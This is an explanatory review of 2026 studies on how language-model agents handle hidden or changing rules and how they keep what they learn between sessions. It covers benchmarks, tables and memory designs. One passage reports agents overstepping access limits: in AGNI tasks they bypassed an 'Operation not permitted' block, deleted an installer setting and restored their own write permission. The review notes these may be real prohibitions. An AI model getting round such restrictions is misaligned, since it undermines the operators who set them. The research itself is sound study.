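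The same model can diagnose a changed rule in one run and fail to in another. In a task about packing two files into an archive, a hidden setting added "raw/" to the front of each filename. GPT-5.4-mini saw the wrong names in both of the runs that Singh and colleagues describe. In one, it identified an inherited setting as a possible cause and switched it off. In the other, it ran the same command again and stopped without fixing the names.

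The evaluation covered seven models on tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. All the models used the same harness. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
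| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones, averages 30.7 points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is small partly because the weaker models had low success rates on the original tasks. GPT-OSS-120B dropped 14.7 points on that benchmark, more than half of its original success rate, while Kimi-2.6 dropped 12.4 points, about a sixth of its original rate. As a share of the original success rate, the average loss is 37% on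 Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Skill at the original tasks also doesn't reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but 12 points worse on the altered ones.

### Recognising a change without finding its cause

Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to mark how far each run got on altered Endless Terminals tasks. The table also shows the share of runs that passed.

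| Percentage of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the plan | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Passed | 74.5 | 35.5 |

The two models recognised changes about equally often. After recognising a change, GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose it 97% of the time and Grok-4.20 only 69% of the time. Grok-4.20 also failed some runs after revising its plan. Those failures may have little to do with adaptation, since it failed 28% of the original tasks too. In 19% of runs, GPT-5.5 never recognised that anything had changed, which could account for up to about three quarters of its failures.

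The weaker models were also more likely to retry an approach that had just failed, and they stopped sooner. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models took less than one extra turn. Asking for more reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini passed 41.5% of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

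In a further test, the researchers used the instruction to tell the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. The other 28% remained even though the agents knew what had changed. A good diagnosis halfway through a task would probably recover less, because an agent that knows about the change from the start never builds a plan on the wrong assumption.

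Some of AGNI's changes look like rules an administrator might have set on purpose. In one task, a script rejects the usual command for starting a server with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful run started the server another way. In another, a setting stops the package installer from searching for packages, and the successful run deleted the setting. The paper's own example of good adaptation is an agent that finds a folder read-only and restores its own write permission. Within the benchmark, these restrictions are obstacles, because the agent can't complete the task without getting past them, but on a company's computers they might be prohibitions, like the locked door that the robot could bypass through the loading bay. Singh and colleagues say that evaluations should also check for violations of operational constraints, and suggest building environments to test whether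 agents respect access boundaries.

### GPT-5.5 built the tasks it was tested on

GPT-5.5 proposed the changes, built the altered environments, helped filter them and judged the runs. It was also one of the seven models tested, which could bias the comparison for or against it.

The changes break assumptions drawn from GPT-5.5's own attempts, so they might hurt it more than a model that works differently. Singh and colleagues found that the models ran into the altered part of the environment in 90.7–99.0% of runs, and that at most 2.7% of runs passed by avoiding it, so this bias is probably small.

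AGNI's filter favours GPT-5.5 because it discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 fails eight times in a row. If two equally good models could each adapt to a different half of the changes, and the filter kept only the changes the first model could handle, the first would score 100% and the second zero. Real models overlap far more, and GPT-5.5 didn't clearly lead on Endless Terminals, where Kimi-2.6 passed slightly more of the altered tasks and both Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had smaller gaps. But the filter makes GPT-5.5's lead over the other models on TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 harder to interpret.

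The contrast with Grok-4.20 also depends on the judge. A judge based on GPT-5.5 may more easily recognize a diagnosis written in GPT-5.5's own style. Grok-4.20 is also far behind on the grading scripts, which don't have this problem, so the difference can't be just an artifact of the judge. However, the judge could have attributed some of the difference to the wrong stage.

### Training on altered tasks

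The same team tried to close the gap by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, first on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. The model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. However, the model passed the altered tasks about a fifth as often as the originals both before and after training. Training had therefore improved its terminal skills without making it better or worse at adapting.

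They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones. Success on the original test tasks barely changed, at 56.2%, but success on the altered ones rose to 27.6%, which cut the gap to 28.6 points. Training on both the original and altered forms of the same 4,000 tasks gave slightly better results on both kinds of test task (59.8% and 29.5%) but a slightly larger gap of 30.3 points, so the smaller gap did not mean better performance.

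ECHO, a different training method meant to teach terminal agents a model of their environment, also helped. Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO on ordinary tasks alone reached 68.7% on the original tasks and 26.3% on the altered ones.

Singh and colleagues also had the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. When they added this request to the prompt of the model trained on paired tasks, its success rate on altered tasks rose from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised the rate to 37.9%. Rewarding particular labels added less than a percentage point at best, and one reward scheme lowered the rate to 25.1%.

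These test tasks all came from the same collection as the training tasks, though none appeared in training. The benefit was much smaller on the altered tasks from another collection, TB-Lite, where training on paired tasks raised success to only 5.0%, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training.

### Knowing the constraint and still lacking a plan

AGNI's agents often failed even when they knew what had changed. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this last stage, revising the plan, with 307 household tasks, such as getting the creases out of a suit. At medium difficulty, each task has about 20 hidden limits on what is available in the house and about 22 on what the user will accept. The agent can't foresee these constraints, but when its plan breaks one, it is told in plain words what is wrong and proposes another plan. If the plan involves an iron, for example, the agent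 might learn that there isn't one, or that the user worries about tools that produce a lot of heat.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, with an accuracy of 67.75%. A plan counts as correct if it satisfies every constraint and scores at least 4 out of 5 from language-model judges for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Gemini-3.1-Pro satisfied every constraint in 91.2% of tasks, but only 34.5% of its answers also met the quality standard.

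Some models also broke constraints they had already been told about, on average about 0.8 times per task. The researchers therefore added a list of all the known constraints to the model's input at every turn. This typically raised the share of plans that broke no constraints by 5 to 15 points, but for three of the four models tested it raised accuracy by less than 3 points. When the researchers instead told the models which quality standards a plan had missed, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but many of the new plans broke constraints that the old ones had satisfied.

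Agents had more trouble with limits set by the user than with limits set by the house. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single preference, such as an aversion to heat, can rule out many tools at once. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

### A rule that changes halfway through

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a hidden rule to discover and then changes it without warning. The agent works in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, where it sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four responses, ordered from mild to strong. The rule determines how strong a response each case needs. The agent knows the four forms the rule could take, such as a weighted sum of some of the numbers or a requirement that several conditions all hold, but not which form applies or which numbers matter.

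An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how each response would score on them. The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

The program normally deletes the details of completed batches from the agent's context, leaving only the scores. The agent is then much like the delivery robot, which receives the size of the fine but not which door it was for. The agent does, however, keep the results of its own test cases.

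The main measure, calibrated accuracy, is

(p − b) / (1 − b),

where p is the agent's average score on a scale from 0 (the worst response to a case) to 1 (the best), and b is what random choices would score. Random choices therefore get 0% on average and perfect ones 100%. The table also shows how many different cases the agents tested and how well they identified what had changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy (%) | Cases tested | Change identified (%) |
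|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The three best models tested far more cases than the rest, but testing more didn't help by itself. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests before every batch, the models that had tested least ran two to five times as many as before, and average accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Those models may have chosen uninformative cases, although the researchers didn't measure this directly.

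Agents did better when the program left the details of completed batches in the context, which gave them evidence they hadn't had to collect. Calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 points. (The paper's discussion of this result counts seven models, not eight.) The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which cut back its own testing more than any other model and did worse, perhaps because it kept relying on cases from before the change.

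Keeping the rule fixed for the whole episode raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. The eight scores in the table average 37%, so the average without a rule change would be only about 43%. Most of these models therefore had trouble learning the rule even when it didn't change, and the weakest gained almost nothing from keeping it fixed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could learn a rule reasonably well, gained 14.7 points. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same either way.

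The six models that were doing better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. They recovered only partly, and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

An agent can check for a change by repeating an old test, because a different result on exactly the same case means the rule has changed. All but the weakest models identified changes better in episodes where they repeated more of their old tests. Yet in 36.3% of comparable episodes, agents described the rule in the same way before and after it changed. Agents also noticed more easily when a different number began to matter than when a familiar one began to work in reverse. In 17.7% of episodes they correctly identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the replacement.

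Agents may still fail when a change is signalled more clearly. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid game where conditions change every 25 steps and the agent can see a log of these shifts. The agent also has to cope with hidden rules, unreliable observations and failed moves. The best of five models won half its games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. The models' ranking changed with grid size, but with 50 games per size, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

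### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Wang and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models but not the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. They also left out every Claude model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced only on 30 September. The best score in their tests, 67.3%, could therefore be well below what the strongest current models can achieve.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a related benchmark, rose quickly in 2026. The benchmark consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A model's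 failure to work out hidden rules in the spring is therefore weak evidence about what models can do in the autumn.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and is the one to use for comparing them. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's context. The model was the same, so the software around it accounts for the difference of 37 points.

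In a long game, a model may work out a rule early on and lose it when the harness drops that part of the history. The model then appears unable to infer the rule. Similarly, it is unclear how much the harness contributed to failures on AdaExploreBench, which deletes completed cases by default, and AGNI, which ran every model in a single harness. An operator should therefore test a model in the harness it will use. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether players can give up an old rule, because they start without any rule for the game, so they can't make the mistake that AdaExploreBench's agents made when they described the changed rule in its old form.

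### A second model that looks for the rule

Two recent methods try to help an agent adapt without changing the acting model's weights. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, a hidden rule requires the agent to stand in front of an object to use it. An agent that tries to pick something up from across the room sees only the reply "Nothing happened", so a small model may keep trying the same thing.

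*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes TTExplore, a method that gives the agent a second model, called the thinker. Every six steps, the thinker reads the whole history, summarises progress, proposes a hidden rule that could explain the recent failures and suggests a new plan. The harness adds this text to the acting model's context.

To train the thinker, the researchers took unfinished runs that might contain mistakes and had it write several analyses of each. A fixed acting model then continued the run from each analysis. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if the acting model made progress and 0 if it didn't. Each continued run contained only one analysis, so it was clear which analysis had earned the reward. Training collapsed in earlier attempts with more than six analyses per run.

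Across five text-based environments, the trained thinker raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 46.7 out of 100, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.9 to 54.3. But it had trained on two of the five, ALFWorld and SciWorld, so it may have learned their rules in advance. Llama 3 8B gained an average of about 33 points on those two and 9 on the other three. Qwen2.5-7B gained 24 and 6.5 points respectively, and its score on PDDL, a set of planning problems, fell from 25.4 to 20.9.

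The thinker adds fairly little running time. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, TTExplore took 1.4 times as long as the agent alone and scored 55.5. Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, scored 54.9 and took 4.7 times as long. Picking the best of five attempts scored 66.3 and took 5.0 times as long. That works in a simulator, but a delivery robot can't undo its other four trips or the fines they incurred.

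### Exploring before the first task

In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the agent explore a new website before it gets any tasks. A language model generates ten users with different aims, and an agent tries out the site as each one. After every action, the agent records what happened, for example that pressing "Go" opened a calendar instead of showing flights. Another model removes trivial and repeated notes, and the harness puts the rest in the agent's context for every later task. This process uses about 7 million tokens per site.

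On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the notes raised GPT-4.1's success on tasks that span several sites from 2% to 23%. There are only 48 such tasks, so it solved about 11 instead of one. The starting figure is strangely low, since the much weaker GPT-4o mini solved 12% of the same tasks without notes. On three of the five individual sites, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the notes than without.

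The paper reports that GPT-4.1 improved by 5 points overall, from 30% to 35%. But weighting the results for each site by its number of tasks gives 33.8% for the baseline and 34.6% with notes, a gain of less than one point. The same calculation matches the paper's figures for GPT-4o mini, which improved from 12% to 18%. On a benchmark of software functions, GPT-4.1 improved from 55.5% to 64.0%.

The same paper also describes a much smaller adjustment that the agent makes during a task. It adds a short list of numbers, δ, to the network's last internal layer:

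scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ.

Here H is that layer's output, and W converts it into a score for every possible next token. Before each action, one gradient step changes δ to make the model slightly better at predicting the text already in its context. If the page has a button called "Go" where the model expected "Search", the word "Go" becomes more likely. Each step adds about 3% to the running time, and the method improved Qwen2.5-14B's success rates by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The method teaches the model which words a site uses, but it wouldn't reveal that a familiar button now does something else.

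The notes could reveal that, but only if the agent explored the site after the change. If the site changes after the agent explores it, the notes become the kind of outdated evidence that may have misled Qwen3.8-27B. TTExplore is partly protected against this because its thinker reviews recent failures every six steps, but neither study tested a rule that changes after the agent has learned it. Chen and colleagues reset δ at the start of each task but explore each site only once, so someone would have to decide when the agent should explore a site again.

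## Why do language-model agents lose what they learned between sessions?

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so whatever an agent learns during a session exists only as text in its context. The next session usually starts with an empty context. An agent that spent an hour learning how a website works would therefore start its next session without that knowledge, unless the harness had saved its notes and put them back into the context.

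Suppose the delivery robot's harness clears its context every night. A robot that searches by halving pays an average of two fines before it identifies the fined door. Over 30 days it pays about 60 fines, when it would have paid only about two if it had kept the answer. A cleverer model wouldn't help much, because even the best search has to start again every morning.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, defines learning in a way that makes the cause plain. An agent has weights θ and a stored state s, which covers the notes, files and skills that the harness keeps outside the model. After experience e, a procedure U updates them:

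(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

If the weights are fixed and the harness saves nothing, θ and s are unchanged after the session, whatever happened during it.

### Three places to keep a lesson

The simplest store is the raw history of every action and result. It leaves nothing out, but it keeps growing. If one trip takes 2,000 tokens to record, 500 trips fill a context window of a million tokens, and a robot that makes 20 trips a day fills it in 25 days. The harness then has to drop something, and dropping the oldest trips may lose the ones that identified door 7. Reading the log also takes computation. A robot that rereads all of it before every trip will have read about 250 million tokens by the time the window is full.

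The model can instead write down what it learned. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests several such methods. With Reflexion, the model reviews each finished episode and writes short lessons about the rules it found, what worked, what failed and what to try next. ReasoningBank turns each episode, successful or not, into a few reusable lessons. With both methods, the harness adds the accumulated lessons to later prompts.

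How useful such a summary is depends on whether the explanation behind it is correct. Suppose that after three trips the robot's note reads "the fined door is 3 or 4". If exactly one door carries a fine, this note is as useful as the full log, because nothing else in the log affects the robot's next choice. But if the fine applies to every trip after 5 p.m., the note is useless, while a log that gives the time of each trip still contains evidence of the actual rule.

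The third place to store what an agent learns is the weights. An update takes up no space in the context, and the agent doesn't have to find the right note. But it can cause catastrophic forgetting, and nobody can read the new weights to check what the agent has learned. It can also make the agent apply a local fact where it isn't true. If one model runs the robots in 100 buildings, an update that teaches it to avoid door 7 in one building may make it avoid door 7 in the other 99.

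### Twenty games with unfamiliar rules

An agent that does better on its fifth attempt at a familiar task may be using knowledge from pretraining rather than from the first four attempts. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that no existing game uses. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. Ten games are identical on every attempt, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the hidden rules.

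An agent plays 15 of the games five times in a row and the five hardest games ten times in a row. It repeats each sequence three times, starting each run with no memory of the earlier ones. Each score is a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible score. The researchers give the five hardest games triple weight.

Four measures summarize an agent's scores across the episodes of a run. The peak is the best score, and the average is the mean score over all episodes. Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few (two at each end of a five-episode game, three at each end of a ten-episode game). Learning slope is the slope of a line fitted to the scores, in points per episode.

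Gain and slope can both be higher for a slower learner. Suppose one agent scores 20, 80, 80, 80 and 80, and another scores 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The first worked out the game after one attempt, but its gain is 30 points to the second's 45, and its slope is 12 to the second's 15. The average reflects the first agent's faster learning, at 68 against 50. It is therefore more useful for a robot when every mistake has consequences, provided the agents being compared started from the same level.

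Eleven models played in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness with file and shell tools. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak (80.1) and average (61.0). Qwen 3.8 Max gained the most (25.2 points, compared with 23.0 for Opus 5.5) but averaged only 51.1.

### Raw records and written lessons

Li and colleagues then held the model fixed and changed only what it kept between episodes. The table shows the results for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a small program that extracts the game's state. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures only from successful episodes.

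| Kept between episodes | Kimi K3: peak | Average | Gain | Slope | Opus 5: peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | +0.42 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Raw histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | +4.69 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 | +2.87 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | +3.35 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 | +2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | +2.59 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 | +2.85 |
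| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | +1.01 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 | +2.52 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | +0.62 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 | +0.43 |

Without memory between episodes, neither model improved. Opus 5 lost 5.1 points, but it carried nothing over from earlier episodes, so the loss must come from chance or from differences between the episodes. The gains from the four best memory methods with Opus 5 differed by less than 3 points, too little to rank the methods with confidence.

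With Kimi K3, raw histories did best on every measure, though they tied with EvoTest on average score. With Opus 5, they led on none. EvoTest had the best peak and average, ReasoningBank had the best gain, and Reflexion had the best slope. Averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, raw histories came first on everything except the peak. That is a good result for a method that involves no analysis, but the logs covered only five or ten episodes, so these tests don't show what happens when a log no longer fits in the context window.

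Agents using Agent Workflow Memory did little better than agents with no memory. The method discards failed episodes, which in a game with hidden rules often contain the evidence of those rules. A robot that saved only the trips on which it wasn't fined would similarly lose its record of what led to fines.

The same two models did better still in OpenCode, where Opus 5 peaked at 74.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, raised that peak to 81.8. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan, while the memory methods follow fixed steps. GPT-5 Mini is an exception to Li and colleagues' claim that OpenCode beats the memory methods when the model is the same. It peaked at 34.0 in OpenCode and 48.7 with no memory between episodes, so a weak model may not benefit from the extra freedom.

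### A wrong rule that the agent obeyed

In GemForge, the player combines ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. In one run, Opus 5 with EvoTest fused jade with opal and got slag. At first, its prompt correctly recorded this as the only fusion it had tried. By the fifth episode, the prompt contained an instruction never to fuse any gems at that level or the next. This ruled out combinations the agent had never tested, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

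One failure had become a general ban, and because the agent obeyed the ban, it didn't find out that the ban was wrong. A raw log would have recorded only that jade and opal had failed to combine. Li and colleagues warn that this case doesn't show that summarising causes the difference in average scores. Another of their runs supports that caution, because Opus 5 made much the same mistake in OpenCode, where its earlier episodes remained available in the session. After one failed fusion, it concluded that it should never combine third-level gems, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

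Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it. The robot would then write "avoid the east wing (one fine, on a trip through doors 1 to 8)" instead of just "avoid the east wing". Anyone who read the longer note, including the robot, could see how little evidence the rule rests on.

An agent's notes can also record what worked without recording why. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini's notes described a policy of always serving the dish at the same menu position. It served the first dish at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. Changing a game's details also slowed learning in some stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the same version repeated and by 2.23 when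 the details changed, while Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

### The best person in each game

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, 21–30 for each game. The best player in each game reached a peak of 84.3 on average, higher than Opus 5.5's 80.1. This average may combine the results of as many as 20 people, because the best player could differ from game to game. The comparison is also between the best of more than 20 players and the average of three runs by the model. If Opus 5.5 had played each game 25 times and only its best run had counted, its peak would probably be higher.

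The top three students in each game had an average peak score of 79.1, just below Opus 5.5's. Their average over all episodes was 53.5, compared with 61.0 for the model. Across all students, the average peak was 43.6 and the average over all episodes was 31.2, below nearly every agent in the study. The students weren't allowed to use code, while agents in OpenCode could write programs to work out a rule.

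The best players did improve faster, by 7.33 points per episode compared with 5.22 for Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues think people explore more. On the games that repeat exactly, they compared the top three players with Opus 5 under the six memory methods. After a drop in score, the players set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). With so few cases, the gap could be chance. The researchers had also selected these players for their high scores, which makes personal bests more likely. The agents' successive attempts were more alike than the players', but the agents included the one without memory, which had no record of what it had already tried.

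### Telling learning apart from ability

A strong model can score well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system on the same problems with and without its accumulated experience. Their measure, normalised gain, is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

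(reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

In one of the six tasks, the agent has to answer 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, using as few queries as it can. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 out of 40 points with its history and 8.20 without it. That is a gain of 13.85 points, or 44% of the possible 31.80. The other tasks are adapting to a codebase, mapping radio transmitters, predicting sales, analysing medical studies and playing poker against an opponent with a weakness.

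The table shows average results for some of the systems. Normalised reward measures overall performance on a scale where GPT-5.4 without any history scores zero. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem.

| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 |
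| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 |
| Notes the model keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Notes the model keeps | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history beat ACE and the model's own notes, but Mem0 matched it on gain, and Mem0's lower reward was within the margin of error. Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

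A large gain can also come from a low baseline. On the medical studies, Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes gained more than any other system, but its total reward was still the lowest, at −0.78. Without the notes it would have been −1.58.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls which tasks follow each other. In its controlled sequences, a later task can reuse evidence, a procedure or part of a solution from an earlier one. In ordinary sequences, nothing guarantees this. A robot that learns about door 7 on Monday can use the lesson on Tuesday only if Tuesday's routes go near door 7, so a test that sends it elsewhere would make every memory look useless. Across coding, research and language tasks, the controlled sequences separated memory designs more clearly than the ordinary ones, which hardly distinguished them. On ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often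 helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

*Continual Learning Exam* is harder to interpret. It has 120 tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* presents this as a sign that agents find sustained learning difficult. But an agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of levels and complete all five in about 24% of tasks. If later levels are harder, an agent could also be learning even though its pass rate stays steady. A run with the memory switched off would help to separate these explanations.

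### When remembering makes an agent worse

In Asawa and colleagues' poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 points over 120 rounds without any memory and only 115 with its own notes. The model won 285 and 317 points without history in two other set-ups, so its first score was probably not just luck. With the full history in context, it won 340.

Their examples from other tasks show two ways a store can fail. One agent, forecasting furniture sales, decided it had predicted too many king-size beds for New York and cut its forecast to about 230 a year for the next five years. After the next result, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. It had kept its records but gave the latest result too much weight. Another agent was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients. Earlier studies contained evidence about 28 groups that the current study couldn't identify, but the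 agent dismissed those groups as irrelevant and gave them all the same estimate.

A lesson from one kind of task can also interfere with another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) stored code-repair skills by task type and retrieved them only for tasks of that type. This raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 with the same stored skills. In a second test of 27 task sequences, the task-specific memory beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

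Memory is still worth having despite these failures. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. Adding another memory system to the harness's built-in one was less reliable, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

A lesson may stop helping even if the harness has saved it. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents play the same game five times with the same hidden rules, and each agent keeps its notes and a record of what its actions did. In the first two rounds of a game about cleaning a river, agents discovered nearly all the cleaning recipes they would ever know. Almost every model's score rose in the second round, but several models' scores then drifted back down. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its improvement. Forgetting may not have caused the declines,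 since the agents also had to respond to each other, and fewer of them ended up doing most of the cleaning.

Some memory loss is hard to notice from an agent's answers. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) warns that an agent used for a long time can keep answering fluently while its memory becomes less precise and similar experiences become harder to tell apart. For example, a robot might remember that a door on the second floor carries a fine but confidently name the wrong door.

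### Whether the weights have to change

Researchers disagree about whether better memory stores and longer contexts can solve this problem. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* treats learning as a change to the weights, so an agent that consults its notes hasn't learned, while *Continual Learning Exam* counts the notes as learning. Under either definition, a robot that reads its note and avoids door 7 stops paying the fine.

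Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, sets out the optimistic case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. On this view, training is inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. For a user, the speed of learning within a session is what matters, and it has been improving. People often need six months in a job before they are productive. If a context could hold those six months, the agent would not need to change its weights. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, similarly expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

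Patel replies that a record can't scale if it grows with every user and every day. When people learn, they compress their experience, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise. He also doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model for very long ones. As evidence, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model's performance may degrade when it runs at a longer context than it was trained on, but he admits he may be reading too much into it.

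He also objects that computing is wasted, estimating that 30–50% of a laboratory's total goes to running models for users, which currently does almost nothing to improve them. Yet an organisation's needs, and the mistakes a model tends to make there, become clear only in deployment. Many skills, such as building a business or winning an election, also can't be practised a thousand times in a simulator, so a model would have to learn them from a small amount of real experience.

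Patel's objections apply better to skills than to single facts. "Door 7 carries a fine" takes one line, and a hundred robots in the same building can share the file. A feel for which doors are likely to carry fines, built up over thousands of buildings, is much harder to write down, and an update to the weights could capture what notes can't. Keeping everything in context worked best in Asawa and colleagues' tests, but their sequences have between 12 and 120 problems, far short of six months of work, so the results don't settle the question.

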